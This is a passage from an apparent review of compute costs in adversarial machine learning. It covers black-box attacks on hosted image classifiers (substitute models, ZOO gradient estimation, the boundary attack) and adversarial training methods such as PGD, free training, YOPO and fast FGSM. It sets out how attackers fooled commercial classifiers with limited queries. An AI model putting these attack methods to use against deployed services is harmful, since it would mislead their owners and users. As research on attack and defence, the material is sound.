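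"Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning" reports an attack on MetaMind, a company that trained classifiers on customers' data and kept the weights private. The attackers uploaded 50,000 MNIST images, and 36 hours later MetaMind's system had produced a digit classifier with 95% accuracy. They then trained a substitute for this classifier, starting from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad and doubling the set six times to 6,400. The substitute classified only 67% of digits correctly, but MetaMind's classifier got 78.7% wrong when the attackers used the substitute to make FGSM examples from the 10,000 MNIST test images. Starting from 150 real test images instead of the drawn digits raised this to 84.2%.

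The 6,400 queries average less than one for each of the 10,000 images. The substitute also did not have to match the target's design. Papernot and colleagues tried nine different networks as substitutes against a target of their own, and between 43% and 76% of the adversarial examples transferred.

The attack took little compute at this scale. When *ZOO* repeated it for comparison, training a CIFAR-10 substitute took 7.8 minutes on one GPU. Queries were more limited, since a paid service may impose a quota or notice unusual traffic, so Papernot and colleagues added a sampling step to stop the substitute's training set from doubling indefinitely. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports attacks on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google that needed only 800 queries each. The Amazon model was a logistic regression, which is far simpler than a deep network and presumably easier to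 imitate.

Substitutes were weaker when the attacker wanted a particular wrong label. In *ZOO*'s comparison, FGSM on a substitute fooled the CIFAR-10 target on 76% of images when any wrong label counted, but on only 11% when the attack had to produce a chosen one. Both results used a very large budget and a substitute of the same design as the target. The paper includes no substitute attack on ImageNet, on the grounds that training a large enough substitute would take too much data and computation. Compute was a limit here only for attackers who couldn't download a suitable model.

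### Estimating the gradient from queries

*ZOO*, short for zeroth-order optimisation, runs the Carlini and Wagner attack without a substitute. It needs the target's probabilities rather than just its label. To find out how one pixel value affects the loss, the attacker raises it slightly, lowers it slightly, and compares the two answers:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x+h e_i) - f(x-h e_i)}{2h}$$

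Here h is a tiny step and eᵢ selects the pixel value. Each value takes two queries, so a full gradient for an Inception v3 image would take 536,406 queries, while someone with the weights would need a single gradient pass. *ZOO* reduces the number of queries by estimating the gradient for only 128 values at a time and updating those values immediately. On ImageNet, it also first restricts the change to a coarse 32 × 32 grid, which it stretches over the image.

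With these savings, an untargeted attack on an ImageNet picture ran for at most 1,500 rounds of 256 queries, or 384,000 queries. It took about 20 minutes on one GTX 1080 Ti, a gaming card, and succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images. In the paper's deliberately hard targeted case, making Inception v3 label a picture of a bagel "grand piano" took 20,000 rounds (about 5.1 million queries) and more than four hours.

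The table lists the measured attacks. The CIFAR-10 query counts are upper limits, calculated from nine values of c with 1,000 rounds each, and *ZOO* often stopped earlier.

| Attack | Target | Attacker sees | Queries | Success rate | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute, from 100 drawn digits | MetaMind classifier, MNIST | Label | 6,400 for 10,000 images | 78.7% | Queries |
| Substitute, from 150 test images | MetaMind classifier, MNIST | Label | 9,600 for 10,000 images | 84.2% | Queries |
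| Substitute | Amazon classifier | Label | 800 in total | 96.2% | Queries |
| Substitute | Google classifier | Label | 800 in total | 88.9% | Queries |
| *ZOO*, untargeted | Own network, CIFAR-10 | Probabilities | Up to 2.3 million per image | 100% | Queries |
| *ZOO*, targeted | Own network, CIFAR-10 | Probabilities | Up to 2.3 million per image | 96.8% | Queries |
| *ZOO*, untargeted | Inception v3, ImageNet | Probabilities | Up to 384,000 per image | 88.9% | Queries |

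The success rates aren't directly comparable. The MetaMind attacks could change each pixel's value by up to 30% of its range, which is tolerable on black-and-white digits but would be obvious in a photograph. *ZOO*, by contrast, looks for changes too small to see.

*ZOO*'s compute was modest. Each query needs only a forward pass, without the backward pass that a gradient requires, so 384,000 queries take no more computation than Carlini and Wagner's most thorough white-box setting. Attacking one image takes 20 minutes on the attacker's own machine. It would take more than four days against a commercial service that answers one query per second, and the service's owner would see hundreds of thousands of nearly identical images from one customer.

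An attacker who sees only labels can also work without a substitute model. The boundary attack, published in 2017, starts from an image that the model misclassifies and moves it towards the original in small steps, keeping only steps that leave the label wrong. A label gives the attacker much less information than a list of probabilities, so decision-only attacks depend even more on being allowed many queries.

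*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) describes an attack on Google Cloud Vision, a ready-made classifier that Google had trained on large amounts of its own data. The earlier substitute attacks on MetaMind, Amazon and Google had all targeted models that the researchers created through their own accounts.

### Free models and free code

Most of these experiments needed little compute because someone else had already trained the model. Carlini and Wagner trained their own MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks but downloaded a pretrained Inception v3. Kurakin and colleagues needed 50 machines to train networks of that type, but anyone could attack a published one with a single GPU. A released model gives the attacker a target, exact gradients, and a substitute for attacking other people's models.

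Researchers also shared attack code. CleverHans, an open-source library, collected working versions of the main attacks, and Foolbox soon offered a similar collection. Carlini and Wagner took JSMA from CleverHans and published code for all their attacks and for training the models they had tested. A year later, *ZOO* built its attack on Carlini and Wagner's code and took the substitute attack from CleverHans. After the 2017 contest, Xie and colleagues could test their defence against the five best entries because the code for all five was public.

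Shared code saved researchers' time more than GPU time, and it wasn't always efficient. Carlini and Wagner made the CleverHans version of JSMA 50 times faster with a slight modification that didn't change its accuracy. The original timing therefore greatly overstated the compute the attack needed.

### Measuring a robust model properly

Ten attack steps at ε = 8 reduced the accuracy of Kurakin and colleagues' ordinary network to 1.8%. Testing an adversarially trained network with only ten steps, however, can badly overstate its robustness. Xie and colleagues tested their best ImageNet model, a large adversarially trained network with added "denoising" layers, at ε = 16 on all 50,000 validation images. The GPU-hours below are estimates based on how fast a similar network ran when Xie and colleagues trained it on Nvidia V100 cards.

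| Attack steps | Gradient passes | Estimated GPU-hours | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 65.3% |
| 10 | 500,000 | 0.8 | 55.7% |
| 100 | 5 million | 8 | 45.5% |
| 2,000 | 100 million | 150 | 42.6% |

The 10-step attack overstated the model's robust accuracy by 13 points. This may be partly because ten steps of 1.6 levels could move a pixel value by only 16 levels. The allowed range is 32 levels wide and the attack starts at a random point within it, so a pixel that started near one end couldn't reach the other. Going from 100 to 2,000 steps lowered the measured accuracy by only another 2.9 points, and Xie and colleagues saw little further drop between 1,000 and 2,000.

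A short attack can also rank models in the wrong order. Xie and colleagues won the 2018 contest with a variant of their model. Under a 10-step attack, the variant scored 56.0%, slightly more than the 55.7% of the model in the table. Under 100 steps, it scored 40.4%, about five points less than that model. The shorter attack also understated the effect of removing one component from their denoising layers, which lowered the score by 3.6 points under 10 steps and 8.7 points under 100.

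A careful evaluation of one robust ImageNet model takes about six days on a single card, which seriously limits how often a small group can revise and retest a model. Testing only 1,000 images would take about three hours and easily expose a defence that doesn't work. But with 1,000 images, chance alone can move the result by about 3 points in either direction, and the denoising layers improved accuracy under the 2,000-step attack by only 3.4 points. Testing the models with and without those layers on the same images reduces the uncertainty somewhat, but a group would still want many more than 1,000 images to confirm a gain of that size.

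The 100-step attack on the full validation set is a reasonable compromise, since it runs overnight on one GPU and its result is within 3 points of the longest test's. Xie and colleagues made a similar compromise even though they had 128 GPUs for training. They used the 2,000-step attack for their main result but reported results for at most 100 steps when comparing variants of their design.

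## Reported adversarial training runs on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The longest test of Xie and colleagues' robust ImageNet model took an estimated 150 GPU-hours, while training a similar model took several thousand. Few groups reported runs of this kind before 2020. Some papers omit the hours, and others omit the type of GPU or the number of epochs.

Mądry and colleagues did not report a training time for their CIFAR-10 network. The usual figure comes from Shafahi and colleagues, who reported about four days on one Titan X card, listed as 5,418 minutes in their results. Wong and colleagues reran the published code on a newer card, an RTX 2080 Ti, in 4,966 minutes. The two times differ by 8%, so 80 to 90 hours on one GPU is a solid estimate.

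Early in 2018, Athalye and colleagues pointed out that nobody had yet shown PGD training to work on ImageNet. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) took up this open question in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, training an Inception v3 network at Google Brain for about six days on 53 P100 GPUs. At the end of the year, Xie and colleagues trained on 128 V100s at Facebook. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, also used Facebook's GPUs, for a variant that gives each training image its own perturbation budget.

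### Hardware, hours and robust accuracy

In the table below, ε is the budget in the test that produced the robust accuracy.

| Group | Data and network | ε | Attack steps in training | Hardware | Hours | GPU-hours (calculated) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues (Google Brain, OpenAI) | ImageNet, Inception v3 | 16 | 1 | 50 machines | Not given | – | 1.5% (iterative, least likely target) |
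| Mądry and colleagues (MIT) | CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 8 | 7 | 1 Titan X | 90 | 90 | 45.8% (20 steps, untargeted) |
| Kannan and colleagues (Google Brain) | ImageNet, Inception v3 | 16 | 10 | 53 P100s | 144 | 7,632 | 3.9% (worst of eight targeted attacks) |
| Xie and colleagues (Johns Hopkins, Facebook) | ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 16 | 30 | 128 V100s | 38 | 4,864 | 49.7% (10 steps, targeted) |
| Xie and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 16 | 30 | 128 V100s | 52 | 6,656 | 39.2% (2,000 steps, targeted) |
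| Shafahi and colleagues (Maryland) | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4 | 2 | 4 P100s | 174 | 696 | 36.3% (100 steps, untargeted) |
| Balaji and colleagues (Facebook, Maryland, Georgia Tech) | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 16 | 30 | 64 V100s | 92 | 5,888 | 22.7% (1,000 steps, targeted) |
| Balaji and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 16 | 30 | 128 V100s | 78 | 9,984 | 23.9% (1,000 steps, targeted) |
| Balaji and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 16 | 30 | 128 V100s | 94 | 12,032 | 27.9% (1,000 steps, targeted) |

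The GPU-hours are only roughly comparable, because a V100 does more work in an hour than a P100 or a Titan X. Three of Kannan and colleagues' 53 cards were backups, so the total for the working cards was closer to 7,200 GPU-hours. Kannan and colleagues don't state how many attack steps they used in training, and the figure of 10 comes from Shafahi and colleagues.

The groups with the most GPU-hours also did not get the highest robust accuracy. The bottom three rows describe Balaji and colleagues' method, which uses extra compute to choose the perturbation budget for each image. After 30 epochs of ordinary PGD training, it tries a slightly larger budget with a 10-step attack. If the attack fools the network, it tries the current budget in the same way, and if that attack also fools the network, it lowers the budget. This adds 10 or 20 gradient passes to the usual 31, which should lengthen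 the whole run by about a quarter to a half, but the runs took about twice as long as Xie and colleagues' on the same number of V100s. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the software.

The extra GPU-hours mostly improved accuracy on unaltered images. With ResNet-152, that accuracy rose from 57.3% under plain PGD training to 67.4%, while robust accuracy at ε = 16 fell from 40.4% to 27.9%. Balaji and colleagues did not report how long their plain PGD models took to train.

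In the oldest run, Kurakin and colleagues trained for about 150,000 iterations on batches of 1,600 images, or 240 million images in all. After the first 10,000 iterations, they replaced half of each batch with one-step adversarial examples. The run took about 350 million gradient passes, 8% of the 4.4 billion in a PGD-30 run of 110 epochs.

These papers list hardware but not prices. At an assumed $1 per GPU-hour, the CIFAR-10 run would have cost $90, and the multi-step ImageNet runs at ε = 16 would have cost between $4,900 and $12,000. Real prices varied with the card and the provider, but the ImageNet runs would have cost far more than the CIFAR-10 run at any plausible price.

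### What researchers said about compute

Shafahi and colleagues made the strongest complaint, that only laboratories with hundreds of GPUs could train robust ImageNet models. They supported this with a footnote citing the 128 V100s and the 53 P100s, so "hundreds" is a slight exaggeration. In their conclusion, they added that few could afford the method.

Wong and colleagues complained that trying out new ideas was slow and that robust training was hard to scale to much larger networks.

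Both papers introduce faster training methods, so their authors had an incentive to stress how slow the old method was. Their complaints are plausible, but they are informed opinion, because neither paper describes a specific project that a group gave up for lack of GPUs.

Kannan and colleagues at Google did most of their ImageNet work on one network, Inception v3, and wrote that they could study one more, ResNet-101, "with the rest of our available computational resources". They thought that studying more architectures would be valuable, but compute limited them to two, even at a company that had 53 GPUs for one project. The remark carries more weight because compute was not the paper's main subject.

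Kurakin and colleagues varied the width of Inception v3 from half to twice the normal number of filters and found that, with adversarial training, wider networks were consistently more robust to one-step attacks. They could not train networks large enough to find where the improvement would stop. They also saved some compute by introducing adversarial examples only after 10,000 iterations, which let them reuse one partly trained network as the starting point for many experiments.

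### What four GPUs could do

The hardware reported in the university papers gives some idea of academic budgets. Shafahi and colleagues ran each ImageNet experiment on one workstation with four P100s. Wong and colleagues used a single RTX 2080 Ti for CIFAR-10 and a machine with four of them for ImageNet. Mądry and colleagues, who worked only on MNIST and CIFAR-10, thanked Wojciech Matusik "for kindly providing us with computing resources".

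Three groups are too few to show what hardware was typical. They worked at well-funded American universities, so many other departments probably had less. But the Maryland group may have used a workstation partly to show that modest hardware is enough, which was its paper's selling point. One of the paper's nine authors had support from the US Defense Department's supercomputing programme. Four GPUs is still a reasonable guess at what one research project could count on.

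At 90 GPU-hours per run, a group with four GPUs could finish about seven PGD-7 runs on CIFAR-10 a week by training one model on each GPU, but it would wait nearly four days for each result. That delay is long enough to discourage casual experiments, which fits Wong and colleagues' complaint about trying out ideas. Some of the delay came from the choice of network and training schedule, since Wong and colleagues later reached similar robust accuracy with PGD-7 in 17 minutes using a different network and a faster schedule.

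On four V100s, adversarial training on ImageNet with PGD-30 would have taken 51 days for ResNet-101 and 69 days for ResNet-152. A group could have waited that long for one run, but Xie and colleagues needed many more to show that their denoising layers helped. Besides the two plain networks, they trained ResNet-152 with each of several kinds of denoising layer, with extra ordinary layers, and with layers that added weights but did no denoising. They also tested a version without one component of the denoising layers, one with denoising throughout the network, and a contest entry based on a different design.

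That makes at least 12 complete adversarial training runs. If all but the first took as long as the plain ResNet-152, they used about 78,000 GPU-hours, which is 25 days on 128 GPUs and more than two years on four. Without the extra runs, a reader couldn't tell whether any improvement came from the denoising or from the larger network. A university group could not have tested the idea properly at this scale.

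Shafahi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with ordinary PGD-2 at a smaller perturbation budget, ε = 4, as a baseline for their faster method. The run took 10,435 minutes, or just over a week, on four P100s. The network classified 64.1% of unaltered images correctly, and 36.3% under an untargeted 100-step attack. If they trained it for 92 epochs, as Wong and colleagues report for the faster method, it took about 350 million gradient passes, roughly as many as Kurakin and colleagues' network took on 50 machines in 2016.

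This run contradicts the claim that robust training on ImageNet required a large cluster. It used an existing method and the same type of card that Google had used a year earlier. The cluster was needed for training with 10 or 30 steps at ε = 16. Kurakin and colleagues had reported results up to ε = 16, and both later company papers tested at that budget. A university group may have avoided ε = 4 because its results would have looked unimpressive beside those at ε = 16, or because reviewers would have asked for the larger budget. In that case, the field's choice of benchmark created much of the need for compute.

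### When the small experiment gives a different answer

Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland co-wrote both the workstation paper and the study with Balaji and colleagues. On the workstation, his group's only ordinary PGD run on ImageNet used two steps at ε = 4. With Facebook's GPUs, he and his co-authors could train three sizes of ResNet with 30 steps at ε = 16. Balaji did that work during an internship at Facebook, as Xie had done his, and such internships were evidently one way for university researchers to get access to 128 GPUs.

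Choosing a perturbation budget for each image had little effect on robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 but lowered it substantially on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, a wide ResNet gained 4.5 points of accuracy on unaltered images, and its robust accuracy under a 1,000-step attack rose slightly, from 44.8% to 46.5%. A smaller ResNet lost 1.2 points of robust accuracy. On ImageNet, accuracy on unaltered images rose by 10 to 12 points, but robust accuracy at ε = 16 fell by 13 to 15 points.

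In both cases the test used the same budget as the plain model's training. At ε = 8, the ImageNet models with individual budgets did better than the plain ones, so the method is still useful to someone who expects weaker attacks. But a group that had only enough compute for CIFAR-10 would have missed the large loss on ImageNet at ε = 16. This is better evidence of a real constraint on scale than any of the complaints, because without the larger runs the conclusion would have been wrong, or at least much too general.

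### Fifty machines without robustness to iterative attacks

The first large ImageNet experiments are the clearest case of compute failing to produce robustness. Kurakin and colleagues' one-step training did very well on their own test. At ε = 16, the network was nearly as accurate on one-step adversarial images as on unaltered ones, and the training lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by only 0.8 points.

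"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" reports that a network trained and tested with FGSM classified 87.0% of the adversarial images correctly but only 76.6% of the unaltered ones. The paper attributes this unexpected result to "label leaking". FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, which leaves a simple pattern that the network can learn to use to identify the label. The paper avoids this by aiming the attack at the least likely label, which doesn't require knowing the correct one.

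Iterative attacks showed how little had changed. The table gives accuracy under the attack that takes repeated steps towards the least likely label.

| ε | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.3% | 29.1% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 7.5% |
| 8 | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| 16 | 0.7% | 1.5% |

Against an attack that takes repeated steps away from the correct label, the adversarially trained network was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one, with 23.2% compared with 25.9% at ε = 16.

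Kurakin and colleagues then tried training on iterative examples, which also failed and noticeably reduced accuracy on unaltered images. They reported this in one short paragraph, without figures. They guessed that the method needed much larger networks, which was reasonable because wider networks had done better in their other experiments.

Later runs make that explanation unlikely. As a baseline, Balaji and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, which has about as many weights as Inception v3, with plain PGD-30. It reached 35.8% accuracy under a 1,000-step targeted attack at ε = 16, so a network of ordinary size can learn a good deal of robustness at this ε.

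The training settings are a more likely cause. In their one-step experiments, Kurakin and colleagues made half of each batch adversarial and gave those images a weight of 0.3, or only 23% of the total weight in the loss. If they kept these settings for iterative examples, training did little to favor robustness at the expense of ordinary accuracy. Their iterative attack also always started from the unaltered image. Kannan and colleagues pointed this out and noted that a random starting point makes the attack stronger and the training more successful.

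Limited compute may still have contributed to the failure. Running PGD-30 on every image for 150,000 iterations takes about 7.4 billion gradient passes, roughly 20 times as many as the one-step run. Even 50 machines would have allowed only a few attempts, and finding a working recipe usually takes more. Mądry and colleagues found one the following year on CIFAR-10, where each attempt took four days on one GPU. They noted that, unlike in the earlier work, training on multi-step attacks did produce resistance to them.

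### Two ImageNet baselines

Kannan and colleagues' plain PGD training run reached only 3.9% robust accuracy. It was the baseline for their new defence, adversarial logit pairing, which other researchers soon broke. Nine months later, Xie and colleagues' baseline, also trained without any new defence, reached 49.7%. It took fewer GPU-hours, though on faster cards, and the two runs differed in nearly every respect.

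| | Kannan and colleagues | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Inception v3 | ResNet-101 |
| Training images | Unaltered and adversarial, with equal weight | Adversarial only |
| Attack steps in training | 10 | 30 |
| Start of the attack | Random | Random in 80% of batches, unaltered image in 20% |
| Batch size | 1,600 | 4,096 |
| Optimiser | RMSProp | Stochastic gradient descent |
| Learning rate | Multiplied by 0.94 every two epochs | Divided by 10 after epochs 35, 70 and 95 |
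| GPU-hours (calculated) | 7,632 on P100s | 4,864 on V100s |
| Test at ε = 16 | Lowest accuracy under eight attacks with up to 10 steps | One 10-step attack with random targets |
| Robust accuracy | 3.9% | 49.7% |

Some of the gap comes from differences between the tests. Kannan and colleagues reported the worst result from a set of attacks, some of which aimed at the least likely label, while Xie and colleagues used only random targets. A matched test would probably bring the two figures closer but is unlikely to bring them very close, because Xie and colleagues' networks also resisted far longer attacks. Shafahi and colleagues cite 35.8% accuracy for the ResNet-101 under many steps, and the ResNet-152 kept 39.2% accuracy under 2,000 steps. In a separate black-box test at ε = 32, the ResNet-152 correctly classified 43.1% of images under all five of the best attacks from the 2017 contest.

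Network size again explains little, because Balaji and colleagues' ResNet-50 was no larger than Inception v3. They also wrote their own code in a different software framework, and their plain ResNet-101 reached 39.1% accuracy against a 1,000-step attack. So the recipe worked for a second team, although that team was at the same company and used similar hardware.

Among the differences in training, the use of unaltered images seems the most likely reason for the weak robustness reported in the two Google papers. Both experiments included unaltered images in every batch, and both produced models with almost no robustness to iterative attacks. Mądry and colleagues and Xie and colleagues trained robust models on adversarial images alone. But the two Google experiments also shared a network, an optimiser, an initial learning rate and a batch size, so the pattern could have several other causes.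 Kannan and colleagues chose the mixture deliberately. They said that it performed better than training on adversarial images alone and helped to preserve accuracy on unaltered images. Their models classified about 72% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 62.3% for the more robust plain ResNet-152.

The number of attack steps is the only item in the recipe that directly adds compute. Going from 10 to 30 steps nearly triples the gradient passes per image. None of these papers varies the steps alone at ε = 16 on ImageNet, so 10 steps may have been too few, and Kannan and colleagues may have needed a recipe that used more compute. Shafahi and colleagues' success with two steps doesn't rule this out, because they used a smaller perturbation budget, which needs fewer steps.

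Spreading a training run over dozens of GPUs also required engineering skill. Kannan and colleagues first let their machines update the network independently, but training converged poorly because some updates relied on outdated weights, so they had to synchronize the updates. Xie and colleagues could follow a published recipe for training on very large batches. A university group with money to rent a cluster would still have needed people who could solve such problems.

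Running the same recipe for longer would probably not have improved the 3.9% baseline, since Kannan and colleagues report that training converged in six days. More GPUs would have helped mainly by letting them try other recipes, such as leaving out the unaltered images. This limit on experimentation affected outsiders even more. A laboratory with four P100s that doubted the 3.9% figure would have needed about 11 weeks to repeat the run once, before changing anything in the recipe.

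## Controlled comparisons of faster adversarial training

Most of the compute in the large ImageNet runs went into the 10 or 30 attack steps on each image. One-step training needs only two gradient passes per image, but researchers had tried it earlier and largely abandoned it by 2017. Between April 2019 and January 2020, three groups found ways to train robust models at close to one-step speed. They timed their methods against PGD training, so their results also show how much of PGD's training time was spent on the attack.

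### Why researchers gave up on one-step training

Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet network resisted one-step attacks but failed against iterative ones. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explained how training can produce such a network. One-step training lowers the loss only on the perturbation found from a single gradient, which may not be the worst one. A network can reach this low loss in two ways. It can become robust, so that no allowed perturbation raises the loss much. Or its loss can curve so sharply around each image that the gradient points in a useless direction and the attack produces harmless images. Tramèr and colleagues called this second solution a degenerate minimum. The training loss is low in both cases, so training does not favour the robust solution.

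"Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses" reported signs of gradient masking in Kurakin and colleagues' adversarially trained Inception v3. On an ordinary Inception v3, a one-step attack reached about 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached. On the adversarially trained version, it reached 7%. The adversarially trained network's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's, but they were misleading. At ε = 16, a one-step attack was more effective when it didn't use the network's own weights. It made the network misclassify 36.3% of images when computed on an ordinary Inception v4, and 26.6% when computed with the network's own gradients.

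Tramèr and colleagues concluded that an attacker can escape the curved region by taking a small random step before computing the gradient, and that a defender can generate the one-step examples on other, fixed networks, because training cannot distort those networks' gradients. A network trained this way won the first round of the 2017 contest, where attackers had no access to the weights. For white-box robustness, they suggested training against stronger attacks, "at a high performance cost".

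### Free training

Shafahi and colleagues started from the fact that ordinary training throws away something useful. The backward pass that computes the gradient for the weights can also deliver the gradient for the pixels at almost no extra cost. Their "free" method uses both:

1. Run the network forward and backward on a batch of perturbed images.
2. Use the gradient for the weights to lower the loss.
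3. Use the gradient for the pixels to move the perturbation by ε in the direction that raises the loss, and cut it back to the budget.
4. Repeat on the same batch, m times in all, then pass the perturbation on to the next batch as its starting point.

The replays are necessary because each backward pass gives only one attack step. To keep the total compute constant, the method divides the number of epochs by m. With 205 epochs and m = 8, each image comes up on only about 26 separate occasions. The attack is also always slightly out of date, since the weights change between steps.

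Shafahi and colleagues compared the method with PGD-7 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, using the same wide ResNet.

| Training | Minutes | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 780 | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| Free, m = 2 | 816 | 91.5% | 33.9% |
| Free, m = 4 | 800 | 87.8% | 41.2% |
| Free, m = 8 | 785 | 86.0% | 46.8% |
| Free, m = 10 | 785 | 83.9% | 46.3% |
| PGD-7 | 5,418 | 87.3% | 45.8% |

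With m = 8, free training slightly beat PGD-7 in a seventh of the time. Its lead was larger on CIFAR-100, at 25.9% against 22.8%. However, m has to be tuned, and Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020), in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, pointed out that choosing it may take several runs, which reduces the saving.

Free training did less well on ImageNet. At ε = 4, a free-trained ResNet-50 kept 31.8% accuracy under a 100-step attack, compared with 36.3% for PGD-2 training, which took 3.5 times as long. Shafahi and colleagues nearly closed the gap by free-training a ResNet-152, which reached 36.0% with about the same accuracy on unaltered images as the PGD-2 model. But the larger network took about 2.4 times as long to train as the free-trained ResNet-50. For nearly equal robustness, free training therefore saved around 30% of the time on ImageNet, far less than on CIFAR-10.

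### YOPO

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, made the attack steps themselves take less compute. A perturbation reaches the rest of the network only through the first layer. By the chain rule, the gradient for the pixels is therefore a product of two parts: a quantity p, which says how the loss responds to the first layer's output, and the derivative of the first layer itself. Computing p takes a full forward and backward pass. YOPO computes it once, holds it fixed, and then updates the perturbation several times using only the first layer:

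$$\eta \leftarrow \eta + \alpha\, p\cdot\nabla_{\eta} f_0(x+\eta,\theta_0)$$

Here η is the perturbation, f₀ is the first layer and θ₀ is its weights. YOPO-m-n computes p a total of m times and updates η n times with each value of p. YOPO-5-3 therefore makes 15 updates to the perturbation with five full passes. Like free training, it also uses those passes to update the weights.

On CIFAR-10 with a wide ResNet, Zhang and colleagues measured the following times on GTX 1080 Ti cards.

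| Training | Minutes | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-3 | 1,134 | 39.2% |
| PGD-5 | 1,574 | 43.9% |
| PGD-10 | 2,713 | 47.0% |
| Free, m = 8 | 667 | 47.0% |
| YOPO-3-5 | 299 | 43.0% |
| YOPO-5-3 | 476 | 48.0% |

YOPO-5-3 trained 5.7 times faster than PGD-10, partly because the YOPO models trained for 40 epochs and the PGD models for 105. Each epoch took 11.9 minutes with YOPO-5-3 and 25.8 with PGD-10, so faster epochs account for a factor of 2.2 and the shorter schedule for the other 2.6. Zhang and colleagues argue that YOPO converges in fewer epochs because it uses every backward pass to update the weights. That may be true, but they report no 40-epoch PGD run, so their results don't show how much worse PGD would have performed with the same cut.

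The PGD baselines in the YOPO paper also seem to have been weak. On a smaller network, a ResNet-18, its PGD-3 model reached 32.5% robust accuracy and YOPO-5-3 reached 44.7%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, later trained the same type of network with only two PGD steps and got 48.4% under a stronger attack. They credit a better learning-rate schedule and step size. PGD-2 takes three passes per image, fewer than YOPO-5-3. Much of YOPO's apparent advantage therefore came from the weak baseline.

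### FGSM from a random starting point

Wong and colleagues noticed that free training takes full FGSM steps and still produces robust models, although FGSM training was supposed to fail. One difference is that free training starts each attack from the previous batch's perturbation instead of from the unaltered image. They suspected that any non-zero start would do, and tried a random one:

$$\delta = \Pi_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\Big(\eta + \alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\Big)$$

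where η is uniform noise over the whole budget and α is 1.25ε. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, plain FGSM training produced a model with 0% accuracy under a 50-step attack with 10 restarts. With the random start and the larger step, the model kept 46.1%, after 12 minutes of training on one RTX 2080 Ti.

The history of one-step training gave reason to doubt that number, because a model can also look robust when its gradients are useless to an attacker. Wong and colleagues therefore trained small MNIST networks with both methods and used an exact solver to check every allowed perturbation at a budget of 0.1. The solver confirmed 96.8% accuracy for FGSM training and 96.7% for PGD training, so the robustness of those networks was real at that budget. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the only evidence is still that strong attacks failed.

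On ImageNet, FGSM training took 12.1 hours on four RTX 2080 Ti cards, and free training took 52.2 hours on the same machine. Under attack at ε = 2, the two models had 43.4% and 43.3% accuracy. These times slightly favor FGSM training, because only that run used half-precision arithmetic, which stores most numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. With half precision, free training took 38.8 hours, 3.2 times as long as FGSM training. This is close to the ratio of total passes, since FGSM training ran for 15 epochs of two passes each and free training for 92 epochs of one. FGSM training was also less accurate on unaltered images, at 60.9% compared with 64.4% for free training.

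### Where the speed-up came from

Wong and colleagues took their training recipe from DAWNBench, a competition to train ordinary classifiers as fast as possible. Two of its techniques, half precision and a cyclic learning rate, work on almost any network. The cyclic learning rate rises steadily to a high value and then falls back to zero, which lets a network converge in tens of epochs instead of hundreds. They applied the recipe to the older methods too, and measured how long each took to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The first two rows below show the older methods with their original recipes, rerun on the same type of card.

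| Training | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7, original recipe | 205 | 1,456 | 4,966 |
| Free (m = 8), original recipe | 205 | 198 | 674 |
| PGD-7, fast recipe | 10 | 105 | 17.5 |
| Free (m = 8), fast recipe | 80 | 13 | 17.4 |
| FGSM with random start, fast recipe | 15 | 25 | 6.3 |

Ordinary training practice cut PGD-7 training time from 4,966 minutes to 17.5, a factor of 284, without any change to the attack. Training needed one-twentieth as many epochs, and each epoch ran 14 times faster. Switching to the one-step attack made each epoch another 4.1 times faster but required 1.5 times as many epochs. This cut training time by a further factor of 2.8, for a total speed-up of about 780 times.

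Speedup factors are a fairer measure than minutes saved, because the minutes depend on the order in which the changes are made. The one-step attack saved only 11 minutes when added after the fast recipe, but the same 2.8-fold speedup would have saved more than two days if it had come first. With the fast recipe, free training no longer saved time on CIFAR-10, since PGD-7 was just as fast.

The factor of 14 per epoch reflects several changes at once. The original recipe trained a wide ResNet, while the fast one trained a much smaller ResNet-18 in half precision and with different code. Wong and colleagues don't measure the effects of these changes separately on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, half precision alone cut the running time by 17% for FGSM training and 26% for free training, which suggests that the smaller network accounts for most of the factor of 14.

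The 45% threshold was a natural choice because it is roughly what the original PGD-7 model achieved, but it hides the advantage of PGD. When Wong and colleagues trained a model with PGD-7 for 40 epochs using the fast recipe, it reached 50.7% in 69 minutes, while FGSM training reached 46.1% in 12 minutes. Their claim that FGSM training is "as effective" as PGD training therefore holds relative to the old PGD result, but not relative to a PGD run with the same improvements. Most researchers would accept 57 more minutes on one card for the extra 4.6 points.

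The 6.3 minutes also exclude the search for the training settings. Wong and colleagues tuned the maximum learning rate separately for each method, then trained models for many different numbers of epochs, three times each, to find the shortest run that passed 45%. This search was practical because the runs were short.

### Which ingredients existed in 2017

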